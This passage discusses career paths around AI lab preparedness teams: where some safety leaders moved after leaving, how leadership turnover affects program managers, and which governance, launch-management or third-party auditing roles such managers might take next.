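Only leaders' moves are known, and they vary widely. Fortune (2025) reports that Madry's new role concerned AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of it. Quiñonero Candela went into recruiting, McCandlish became Anthropic's chief architect, and Scandinaro moved to a competitor. Leadership turnover also affects program managers, because someone who takes a job because the head of preparedness is influential may be working for a different person a year later.

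Public sources do not show what jobs program managers take next, but their experience would suit several existing roles. For example, Google DeepMind's governance manager should ideally have managed outside testing or audits, and a program manager who has prepared records for embedded evaluators could claim that experience. Others could move into launch management for higher pay, or join the firms that will audit developers in Illinois from 2028. Under the Illinois rules, a former employee who still owned shares in a developer would probably have to sell them before auditing it.
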